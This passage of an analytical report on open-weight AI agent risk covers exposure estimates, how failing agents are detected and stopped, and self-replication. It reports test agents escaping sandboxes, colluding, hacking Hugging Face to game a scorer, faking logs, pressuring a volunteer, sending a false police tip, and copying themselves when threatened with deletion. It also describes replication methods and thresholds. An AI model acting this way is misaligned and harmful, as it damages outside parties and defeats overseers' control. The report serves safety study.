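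Estimating the rate in the world also requires knowing how common each set-up is. Companies that host open-weight models for others have some of that information. Two dozen providers of GLM-5.3 could replay samples of their customers' agent traffic, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and publish only the totals. The sample would miss operators who run the weights on their own machines unless they volunteered their logs, which the most reckless are unlikely to do.

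## How long released models keep running, and how much

The expected number of failures also depends on exposure, the total number of runs. Most models lose their users fairly quickly, though people who worry about permanent availability sometimes write as if the number of runs had no limit.

### Available forever, used for a while

Suppose operators start running a new open model as an agent at a rate of 1 million runs a year, and the rate then falls steadily, halving every year. The total number of runs is the starting rate times the halving time in years, divided by ln 2 (about 0.693). That comes to 1.44 million runs, even if the files stay available forever. Half of them happen in the first year and 97% in the first five. A failure that occurs on average once in a million runs has a 76% chance of happening at least once, and one that occurs once in 100 million runs has a 1.4% chance.

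| Use after starting at 1 million runs a year | Total runs | Chance of a one-in-a-million failure | Chance of a one-in-100-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every six months | 0.72 million | 51% | 0.7% |
| Halves every year | 1.44 million | 76% | 1.4% |
| Halves every three years | 4.33 million | 99% | 4.2% |
| Stays level for 30 years, then stops | 30 million | over 99.99% | 26% |

Real use won't follow such a neat curve, and a few operators might never stop using the model. If they kept up 10,000 runs a year, 1% of the starting rate, it would take them 144 years to add another 1.44 million runs. A small permanent group therefore matters less than use in the first few years, unless its members are much more reckless than everyone else.

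The starting rate matters at least as much as the decline. A model that began at 100 million runs a year would have a 76% chance of producing even the one-in-100-million failure. Nobody publishes counts of runs, but they can be roughly estimated from the OpenRouter token traffic that Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied in *State of AI*. Programming requests there routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, so a 40-step run might use 800,000 tokens. DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. If 8% of those tokens came from agents, the same share as in all OpenRouter traffic in October 2025, DeepSeek's models made about 1.4 million agent runs that year on OpenRouter alone.

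The estimate could be too high, because people used DeepSeek mostly for role-play and casual chat. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every other host and all private machines, and the agentic share of OpenRouter traffic has since reached 76%. A million runs a year is probably a modest figure for a popular model today. A hundred million runs would take about 80 trillion tokens, close to the roughly 100 trillion that the study covers for all models together.

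### How use rises and falls

The fastest declines are on OpenRouter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists Meta's Llama models at 37.4% of the platform's open-model tokens in January 2025. By August, no Llama model was among the month's ten most used open models, the only ones the figures cover. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January, when a Xiaomi model released the month before had 27.2%. The investor Tunguz says the lead among open models also changed repeatedly in 2026.

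A model's share of growing traffic can fall without the model running less often. Still, Aubakirova and colleagues also followed groups of users from month to month and found that most stopped using the model they had tried. Every group that tried Llama 4 Maverick left quickly, although some DeepSeek users came back after trying alternatives. OpenRouter users can switch models by changing little more than a name in a request. An operator who has bought hardware and built an agent around one model would probably switch more slowly.

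Scientists are slower to switch models. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose, peaked and then fell. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about eighteen months. With each later release year, the time that use stayed above half its peak fell by 23%. Release year predicted this lifespan much better than whether the weights were open, so there is little sign that open weights alone keep a model in use longer.

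Papers appear months after the work they describe, and few involve agents. The study also leaves out models whose use was still rising. But together with the OpenRouter figures, it makes a halving time of a few months to two years look reasonable for most models.

Download counts, however, suggest that older models stay in use. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year figures, reports that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and that thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. But one of the most popular, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, only turns text into numbers for search software and could not work as an agent.

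Much of this traffic involves no real use. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, and automatic testing systems make many of those requests. For example, tests for vLLM, a program for running models, automatically download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). Download counts can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and run it on hundreds of servers.

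To limit the effect of the automatic traffic, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model is less than a year old. That is sensible for measuring popularity, but it removes the period that matters for the argument about permanent availability. Their filtered figures can't show whether people still run three-year-old models, because the filter excludes downloads of models that old on the assumption that such use is negligible.

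Other signs of interest fade even sooner. Hugging Face (2026) puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks, citing *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025). That paper tracked comments and proposed changes on Hugging Face, and only 8.5% of 1.1 million models had any. People can go on running a model long after they stop discussing it, so six weeks is a poor guide to how long agents keep working.

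Individual models can also differ widely from the average. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was at 19 times that benchmark after a week and 20 times after six months. MiniMax M2.1 started at four times the benchmark and fell below it within three months.

### Hosting companies, private machines and hardware

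Nobody seems to have measured how much open-model use goes through hosting companies and how much happens on private machines. Open models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, but its records exclude models that people run themselves. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that this gap matters most for small models, the ones people most often host privately. The Mozilla.ai blog post *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* likewise disputes that small models' falling share on OpenRouter reflects a real fall in use.

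Hardware gives a rough idea of the division for the largest models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chips that two of them needed in early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight NVIDIA H100s in a compressed form, and twelve at full precision with the longest inputs. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone cost $200,000 to $300,000. DeepSeek V3 needed eight of the newer H200s, for about $256,000. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each, would need about 20 H200s just to hold the weights, which would cost about $640,000 at the same price per chip.

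Few operators will buy the hardware to run a very large model for one agent. Some will rent machines by the hour, but most people who use the largest models probably go through a host. A host has to keep all the weights in memory even when it gets few requests, so once demand falls far enough, it can earn more by using the chips for a newer model. Use of a very large model could therefore stop quite abruptly, although the files remain.

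Small models have no such cut-off. Qwen3.8 27B runs on one powerful workstation, and an operator who already owns one pays little more than the electricity to keep an old agent running. Models like this probably make up most of the long tail of use. They are weaker agents, but no hosting company can observe them or switch them off.

The size of the models people can run themselves is also growing. The AI Wire reports that llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, now handles compressed versions of models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights. These still need an enormous amount of memory, so they are mainly for enthusiasts for now.

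### Why exposure may not fade

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given test score had been dropping about thirteenfold a year. At that rate, an operator who spent the same amount each year could start thirteen times as many runs of the same quality as the year before. However, much of the saving presumably comes from newer models that reach the old score with less computing. Old models become cheaper to run only through better chips and software. The engineer at the online shop has little reason to keep an old model if a new one makes the same repairs for a thirteenth of the price. Cheaper AI is therefore likely to increase the total number of runs across all open models while shortening the time each one stays in use.

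Old weights also stay in use as the base for models with new names. Meta released few models in the year to March 2026, yet Lambert and Brand found that about 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were still built on Llama. The number of derivatives built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 113,000 in March 2026 to 151,000 by August. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has been downloaded about 25 million times, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. According to The AI Wire, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights are built on Chinese ones.

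Other people also republish the same weights in compressed form. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and the largest share, 16.4%, went to LM Studio's community page, which mainly repackages other developers' models. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%. Anyone who judges how long a model stays in use by its original name alone could miss much of that use. For some purposes, Longpre and colleagues credit each download to the original model it derives from, which is the right approach for a flaw in the original weights. But a derivative inherits the flaw only if further training leaves it in place, and hardly anyone checks whether it does.

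People may return to an old model if they learn how to improve it. A commenter on Dickson's post gave the example of a cheap upgrade that added reasoning to Llama 3 405B. The commenter would measure the spread of open models by their training compute and how well they predict text, since those limit what anyone can add later. But the commenter conceded that the Llama upgrade made little difference in practice. DeepSeek-R1 was already public and much cheaper to run, so hardly anybody needed an upgraded Llama.

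That concession suggests that old weights would matter most if governments or developers stopped new open releases, for example after a frightening incident. Use of a model falls because better ones replace it, and the newest models already in circulation would then have no open successors. Their use might level off instead of halving, and people would have a stronger reason to improve them. A halt could still be worthwhile, but estimates that assume use of existing models would keep falling at the old rate could overstate its benefits.

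Successors can also share the flaws of the models they replace. Suppose developers release one model a year for ten years, and each starts at a rate of 1 million runs a year that halves annually. Together the models will make about 14.4 million runs. If all ten share a failure that occurs once in 100 million runs, the chance that it ever occurs in any of them is 13%, compared with 1.4% for a single model. If each new model starts with twice as many runs a year as the one before, the total is nearly 1.5 billion runs, and the expected number of failures is about 15.

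This calculation assumes that the flaw persists for ten years at an unchanged rate. Shared ancestry makes that more plausible; GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, for instance, have the same base. But a developer of open models could reduce a known flaw as sharply as Anthropic reduced sandbox violations between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and halving the failure rate with each release would cancel a doubling of use. For flaws that developers don't know about or don't try to fix, what matters is the total exposure across all open models with the flaw.

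### Data that would settle the question

The most useful figures would be monthly counts of agent runs for each model, continued for several years after release. Hosts could produce much of this from existing records. OpenRouter already logs which model handled each request and whether the model called a tool, so it could publish complete series instead of a monthly top ten. Hugging Face has started to record which agent programs, such as Claude Code, contact its site, but not which model each program uses. Its monthly figures also vary widely, with Claude Code's share at 68% in April 2026, 6% in May and 44% in July.

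Use on private machines is harder to measure. Developers of programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp could ask users to share a monthly run count and an identifier for the weights, and researchers could survey randomly chosen companies to check how much the volunteers differ from other users. Researchers would also need to trace derivative models back to their base models, which Casper and colleagues list among the unsolved technical problems of open-weight safety.

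DeepSeek-R1, published in January 2025, would be a good first case to check. If its agent runs have fallen to about a quarter of their peak two years after release, it is fair to assume that they halve every year. If they have instead settled at a tenth of the peak and stay there, about fourteen years at that level will add as many runs as yearly halving from the peak would produce in total.

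## Whether a failing agent can be noticed and stopped

A failure does less harm if somebody notices it early, and is less likely to recur if somebody corrects the cause. Closed and open-weight models should differ most clearly here, because the provider of a closed model can watch, halt and change every copy. In the summer of 2026, two leading providers discovered that their own agents had attacked outsiders during tests, and although both had all of these powers, they used them late.

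### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving agents 898 puzzles in which they had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the puzzles, some of which were probably impossible.

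According to OpenAI's technical report, agents stuck on these puzzles found ways to use an internal service to leave notes for one another and reach the internet. They picked up login details that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Nobody told the agents to attack anyone, and they did all of it to try to pass the test.

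OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for six days. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A few agents refused, but more than 90% of the 533 already established on the board when the attack began took part, even though agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

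These were correlated failures on a large scale. Most of the agents had the same weights, many had the same kind of impossible task, and all were reading the same messages. As in Vaid's experiments, a failure rate measured on single agents would not have predicted well what the group did.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion first. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible.

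OpenAI had already missed several chances to find out. The first note on the message board dates from 12 May. In late May an internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet, but the people in charge of security incidents did not understand what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' heavy use crashed the internal service on 4 July. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. It rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

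The alert that finally led OpenAI to the link with the Hugging Face break-in came on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the two companies could tell they were probably looking at the same event. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

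OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. On 20 July it blocked the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked away the weights. Although OpenAI kept every copy on its own systems, it did not find and shut down the last version until 29 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that automatic monitors now read the reasoning and actions of agents in training and testing, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A severe alert pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it gives customers could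 cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the behaviour they were then tested on.

### Two more tests of providers

AISI had its own incident the same month, while running a hacking challenge 122 times in total with seven models. Internet access was on and the developers' misuse filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's limits, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent created several fake identities online and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

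The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its machines, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI credits its own procedures for the discovery and mentions no warning from Anthropic or OpenAI. The providers had agreed to switch off the filters most likely to raise an alarm, so the lack of a reported warning is weak evidence about how well they monitor ordinary customers. The incident is good evidence that an operator can stop a failing agent without the provider's help.

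After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, beginning in April. A testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, although the models had used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that it found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious.

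On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. In one case, described in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police form to say that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic also found models exploiting flaws on outside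 servers and getting round restrictions on paid data. It has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

| Incident in 2026 | First harmful act | Who noticed first | Time until anyone identified the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 days |
| AISI's hacking challenge | 25 July | AISI | 3 days |
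| Anthropic's agents at three organisations | April | Anthropic, for at least two of the three | About 3 months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | About 2 months |

No provider stopped the first harmful act in any of these cases. Their advantage came afterwards, when OpenAI could shut down every copy of the prototype and Anthropic could search months of stored transcripts. The police tip is the clearest example, because without those transcripts it would have remained another piece of spam and the police would never have known that a machine had written it.

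All four incidents also happened in testing, where many normal safeguards were off. Providers may be better at noticing and stopping failing agents used by paying customers, because those agents run with the safeguards on. They may also be worse at it, because they often can't tell whether a customer has authorised an unusual action.

### The same agents on downloaded weights

Suppose a small security company had downloaded an open-weight model as capable as OpenAI's prototype and given thousands of agents the same puzzles on its own servers.

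The company would have been well placed to see them, because anyone who runs the weights can keep all of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI's new monitors rely on. But OpenAI had that reasoning too, along with a security team on call, and the warning signs still went unrecognised for almost ten weeks. A small company would probably do worse, and nobody else would have a copy of its logs. If it deleted them every month, a search like Anthropic's would be impossible.

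The logs might not be reliable, either. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, agents had faked the results of some commands while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The faked results were small tests, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. A company that kept its only log on a machine the agents could alter would have less reason to trust that log.

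Tracing the attack would have been harder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reconstructed the break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events, but Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. Investigators could have followed the accounts and rented machines to the security company, much as the OpenAI server name pointed to OpenAI, but they would have had to ask the security company which model it was running. The developer of the weights could not have helped, because it would have had no record of the runs to compare with Hugging Face's records.

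The security company could switch off its own agents, but neither it nor the developer would have a list of everyone else running the same weights. OpenAI also stopped work on models derived from its prototype. Doing the same for a popular open model would mean finding tens of thousands of derivatives, many of them renamed.

The developer could still publish a corrected version, but its benefit would depend on who installed it. In the earlier example, one reckless run in 1,000 caused nearly all the failures. If every careful operator installed a perfect fix and no reckless one did, the fix would reach 99.9% of runs but prevent only about 1% of failures.

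A closed provider's fix reaches even careless customers, because they don't have to do anything. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to detect attempts to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic could apply a tool like this to all its hosted runs on the same day.

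Central control also has two weaknesses. An update that reaches every copy can spread a new fault to every copy, as happened with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o. A correction may also not work. When OpenAI repaired its internal service in early July, it removed the route the agents had used but not their tendency to look for one, and they found another within a few days.

### What works without a provider

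The operator's own controls matter most. AISI stopped its agents within an hour because it was monitoring its network and had staff who knew what to look for. The online shop has neither, but it could still give its agent a separate account with few permissions, block connections to all but a few addresses, and have a second model check risky commands before they run. OpenAI's tests suggest that such measures can help a lot. The hundredfold reduction came from instructions and software around the model, with no change to the weights, and in a separate test a reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Operators of open-weight models can build similar protections, but they can also leave them out, as OpenAI and AISI did when they wanted to measure full ability.

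Companies that host open models can do much of what a closed provider does, including keeping logs, suspending customers and replacing faulty weights for everyone they serve. If most runs of the very large models go through hosts, a few dozen companies could move a large share of those runs to corrected weights within days. A business that rents an open model from a conscientious host may be better protected than one that rents a closed model from a negligent provider. So for stopping failures, whether a model is rented or self-run may matter more than whether its weights are open.

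However, a customer suspended by one host can move to another, and no host has to install a developer's correction. Companies that rent out bare machines see even less. During the July attack, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its platform was never compromised, so it may have had little sign that anything was wrong.

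A target can defend itself in the same way against any model. Hugging Face caught the July intrusion without knowing what was behind it, then analysed the logs with an open model. The volunteer who turned down the malicious code had no special tools, and a spam filter dealt with the false police tip. But two of the three organisations that Anthropic's agents entered had noticed nothing, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases. Software fixes also help against any model. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the company that makes the service, and an update protects anyone who installs it from both open and closed agents.

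Open weights also help after a failure, because outsiders can examine the model itself. METR could read what OpenAI's prototype had written but could not run it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer run it either. If the attack had involved an open-weight model, researchers anywhere could have put the same weights in the same situation, measured how often the model attacked, and tested whether a proposed fix worked. They might also have found the tendency before anyone was hurt. Because nobody can withdraw open weights, this evidence stays available even for old models.

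The weights alone would not show where the behaviour came from. OpenAI had the training records, so it could tell that cheating had become more common during the prototype's training. Unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, had increased sharply. The Decoder reports that METR's proposals for investigating such incidents include searching the training data for similar behaviour and retraining without parts of it to see what changes. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish their training data. Researchers who find a flaw in downloaded weights can warn operators but can't make them act.

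### Few known incidents with open-weight agents

All four incidents in the table involved closed models. In the best-documented failure of an open-weight agent covered so far, a Kimi K2.5 agent wiped its owner's email set-up during a research trial in which twenty people tried to provoke mistakes. Few failures in ordinary use have been traced to an open-weight model.

Open-weight agents may cause fewer serious incidents than closed ones, because they have been some months behind in hacking ability and the most dangerous experiments take place inside the leading companies. But the record would look much the same if nobody were finding their incidents. Anthropic's cases came to light because one company held the transcripts and chose to search them, and no organisation holds a comparable collection for an open model. Suppose closed and open agents each caused 100 incidents, and investigators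 identified the model in half of the closed cases but only one in twenty of the open ones. The public record would then link 50 incidents to closed models and 5 to open ones.

The Hugging Face case was nearly left out of the record. In mid-July the attack was well documented, but the model behind it was unknown. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI, but if a small operator on rented machines had been responsible, the model might still be unknown.

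### Measuring the difference

Researchers could measure how quickly operators notice a failing agent by staging a failure. Operators would agree in advance to a harmless drill without knowing the date. Their agent would then start misbehaving, for example by sending made-up customer records to a server that the researchers run. The researchers would record who noticed, how long it took and whether the agent was stopped. They would compare three groups: customers of closed providers, customers of companies that host open models, and people running open weights themselves. If 80% of one group noticed within a day and 60% of another, about 80 operators in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Volunteers would probably be more careful than average, so the results would overstate how well all three groups notice and stop failures.

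The effect of corrections is easier to study because hosts already have most of the data. When a developer publishes a safer version of a model, hosts could report what share of agent runs still use the old version after a week, a month and a year. A closed provider's power to correct every copy at once matters fairly little if 95% of runs have moved within a month, and a lot if half are still on the old version after a year. The most useful figure would be the share of failures that the correction prevents, but calculating it requires knowing whether the operators who update are the ones whose agents were failing.

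Incident reports could also follow a common form that lists the exact version of the weights, who was hosting them, which safeguards were on, who noticed the failure, and when the last affected copy stopped running. OpenAI and AISI have published much of this for the July cases. For an open-weight model, the last entry will usually be blank. A collection of these reports would show how often the same failure recurred elsewhere.

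## Whether one failure somewhere could grow into a catastrophe

Most agent failures are contained, meaning they end even if nobody notices them. When the online shop's agent deletes the backups, its run finishes and the damage stops at one shop. If this happens to a thousand shops, the total loss is about a thousand times as large. Fortune (2026) reported a similar failure in March, when a Meta safety director's agent deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop.

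In a self-sustaining failure, the agent keeps running after its operator has lost control of it, perhaps by starting copies of itself on other machines. The harm then no longer depends on how many runs operators start, so one such failure could do more harm than all the contained ones together. Contained failures are frequent enough that more of them are nearly certain, but that is very little evidence about self-sustaining failures, which could be far rarer or effectively impossible with current models.

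### How a rare loss can dominate the total

Suppose again that one run in a million fails and that operators start 10 million runs. Suppose also that a contained failure costs $50,000, and that one failure in 10,000 sustains itself and ends in a catastrophe that costs $100 billion.

| Kind of failure | Expected number | Cost of each | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
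| Self-sustaining | 0.001 | $100 billion | $100 million |

A catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening but accounts for 99.5% of the expected damage. Halving that chance would save $50 million on average, compared with $250,000 from halving the number of contained failures.

A long record of small failures is weak evidence about whether a later one could become a catastrophe. If investigators studied 1,000 failures and found that all were contained, the true share of self-sustaining failures could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the same rule that applies to clean tests. If each self-sustaining failure caused $100 billion in damage, the expected damage per failure could be as high as $300 million, even though the recorded average was $50,000.

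These figures are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. Risk analysts usually split an event into steps and estimate a probability for each. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, argue that this doesn't work for loss of control because there is no established list of steps, no catastrophic case has happened, and tests of how often models would try to cause one are immature. Existing data can't show whether one failure in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe or one in 10 billion, though the expected damage in this example would be $100 million at the first rate and $100 at the second.

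### The race between copies and shutdowns

An escaped agent becomes a large problem only if new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts the equation that ecologists use for animal populations. In each period, each of *N* agents tries once to set up more agents. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. A fraction μ of the existing agents disappear because they run out of money or defenders shut them down. The expected change per period is *N*(κ*q* − μ), so the population grows only if κ*q* is greater than μ.

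Suppose each agent makes one attempt a week, 10% of attempts succeed, and a success adds two agents. If defenders remove 30% of the agents each week, an agent lasts a little over three weeks and adds about 0.67 agents. One escaped agent then leads to about three in total before they are all gone. If defenders remove only 10% a week, each agent adds two before it is removed, and the population grows by about 10% a week. At that rate, growing from one agent to 10,000 would take nearly two years.

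Permanent availability makes a lasting outbreak nearly certain only if agents can copy themselves faster than they are shut down. With the lower shutdown rate, a single escaped agent has about a 59% chance of dying out early through bad luck, but after five separate escapes the chance that at least one takes hold is 93%. With the higher shutdown rate, every escape dies out, however many there are, though copying could later outpace even that rate as models improve.

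Crawley and Tanaka assume that cooperating agents share discoveries, so a group's chance of success rises with its size. A small group may then shrink while a larger group of the same agents grows. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to keep up with losses. Each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the population grows only above about 460 agents.

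That threshold depends heavily on how much cooperation helps. Crawley and Tanaka estimated this gain using OpenAI's published tests, in which groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents attacked known software flaws. The threshold in the example would be about 1,800 agents with their lowest estimate and about 90 with their highest. They warn against extrapolating from three group sizes, and the tests did not involve setting up new agents. Their basic model also makes growth look easier than it would be, because it assumes that computing power never runs short and that a larger population is no easier to detect.

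If cooperation matters this much, an operator who runs thousands of agents together is more of a worry than a careless operator with one agent. About 1,200 agents shared notes before and during the attack on Hugging Face, so groups large enough to matter already form.

### What an agent would need

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to run without a human sponsor. Its income would have to cover running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and repeating failed work. It would also have to spread over several hosts, because an agent on a single server stops when the hosting company closes the account, however much money it has. It would have to set up new copies faster than others took them down, and to last for years it would have to adapt as companies changed their defences.

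Earning the money is probably harder than it sounds. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that made about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Renting a chip that can run a small open model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $170 to $340 a week, so the income might just have covered one copy. They also cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, but that figure is out of date, since Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. But Fable is a closed model, and the index measures the quality of the work, not whether an agent could win the contract, get paid and make a profit.

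An agent could instead steal resources. According to Fortune, a Chinese agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency in March 2026. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka treat this as a precedent for what agents might do.

Open weights remove one obstacle to an agent running independently. A closed model would first have to get its own weights out of a company that guards them. Without the weights, its copies would contain only the agent software and would still have to send requests to the provider, as *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) explains, and the provider could stop them all by refusing those requests. An agent built on an open model has to move files much larger than the agent software alone, but anyone can download those files and no provider can cut the copies off.

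Published weights could also help a closed agent that has gone wrong by letting it install an open model in place of its own. Its copies would then run on a different and usually weaker model, which might not continue what the first agent was doing.

### Tests of the ability to spread

Researchers have worried about this for several years. In 2023 the evaluations team that later became METR studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", which *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) defines as the ability to gather resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that this definition does not require a model to steal its own weights. The definition therefore fits open models well. METR's 2024 threat model of "rogue replication"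 described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a danger in their own right.

The leading companies have since given less weight to the danger of rogue replication. Anthropic first treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. METR still considered the risk when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and judged that incremental improvements on models of that kind were unlikely to pose it. The strongest open models have probably passed that level since, so this judgement now offers little reassurance about them.

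*RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, divides autonomous replication into 20 families of tasks. They test whether an agent can obtain weights, set itself up on new machines, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access while staying outside human control. The best of seven leading models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This threshold is low, since a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts meets it. Models were good at buying computing power but struggled to set up lasting deployments, get past realistic protections on weights, or pass identity checks.

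Protections on weights are not an obstacle for open-weight models, but the other two obstacles remain. The tests are old, used simulated services, and covered the parts of replication separately. UK AISI argues that a model that can't do the parts probably can't replicate, but does not claim that a model that can do them will succeed in replicating.

In a newer experiment that combined several steps, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of an open model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The table excludes runs in which the model refused.

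| Model doing the work | Weights | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |

In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and copied itself to three more in under three hours, without human help after the first instruction. Each copy launched the next attack.

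This is good evidence that small open models can do the copying, but weak evidence that they could spread on the real internet. Each target had one easy flaw, no defences and the right hardware, and the agents knew where to find it. Air and colleagues did not test whether agents could find suitable machines for themselves, which they think is probably the main obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B also refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and it produced a copy in only 7% of all runs. Fine-tuning the model not to refuse would remove that protection.

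The agents were also following instructions. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own evaluations, although the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models do sometimes try under pressure. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, where one scenario marked the agent's deployment for deletion, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves. An operator who wants an agent to spread can tell it to, and can give it starting money and a verified identity. Qu and colleagues think someone might release such an agent for profit or as an open-ended experiment. A deliberate release would be harder to deal with than an accidental escape, because several of the obstacles that would stop an accidental escape would be gone from the start.

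### Small rogue deployments inside companies

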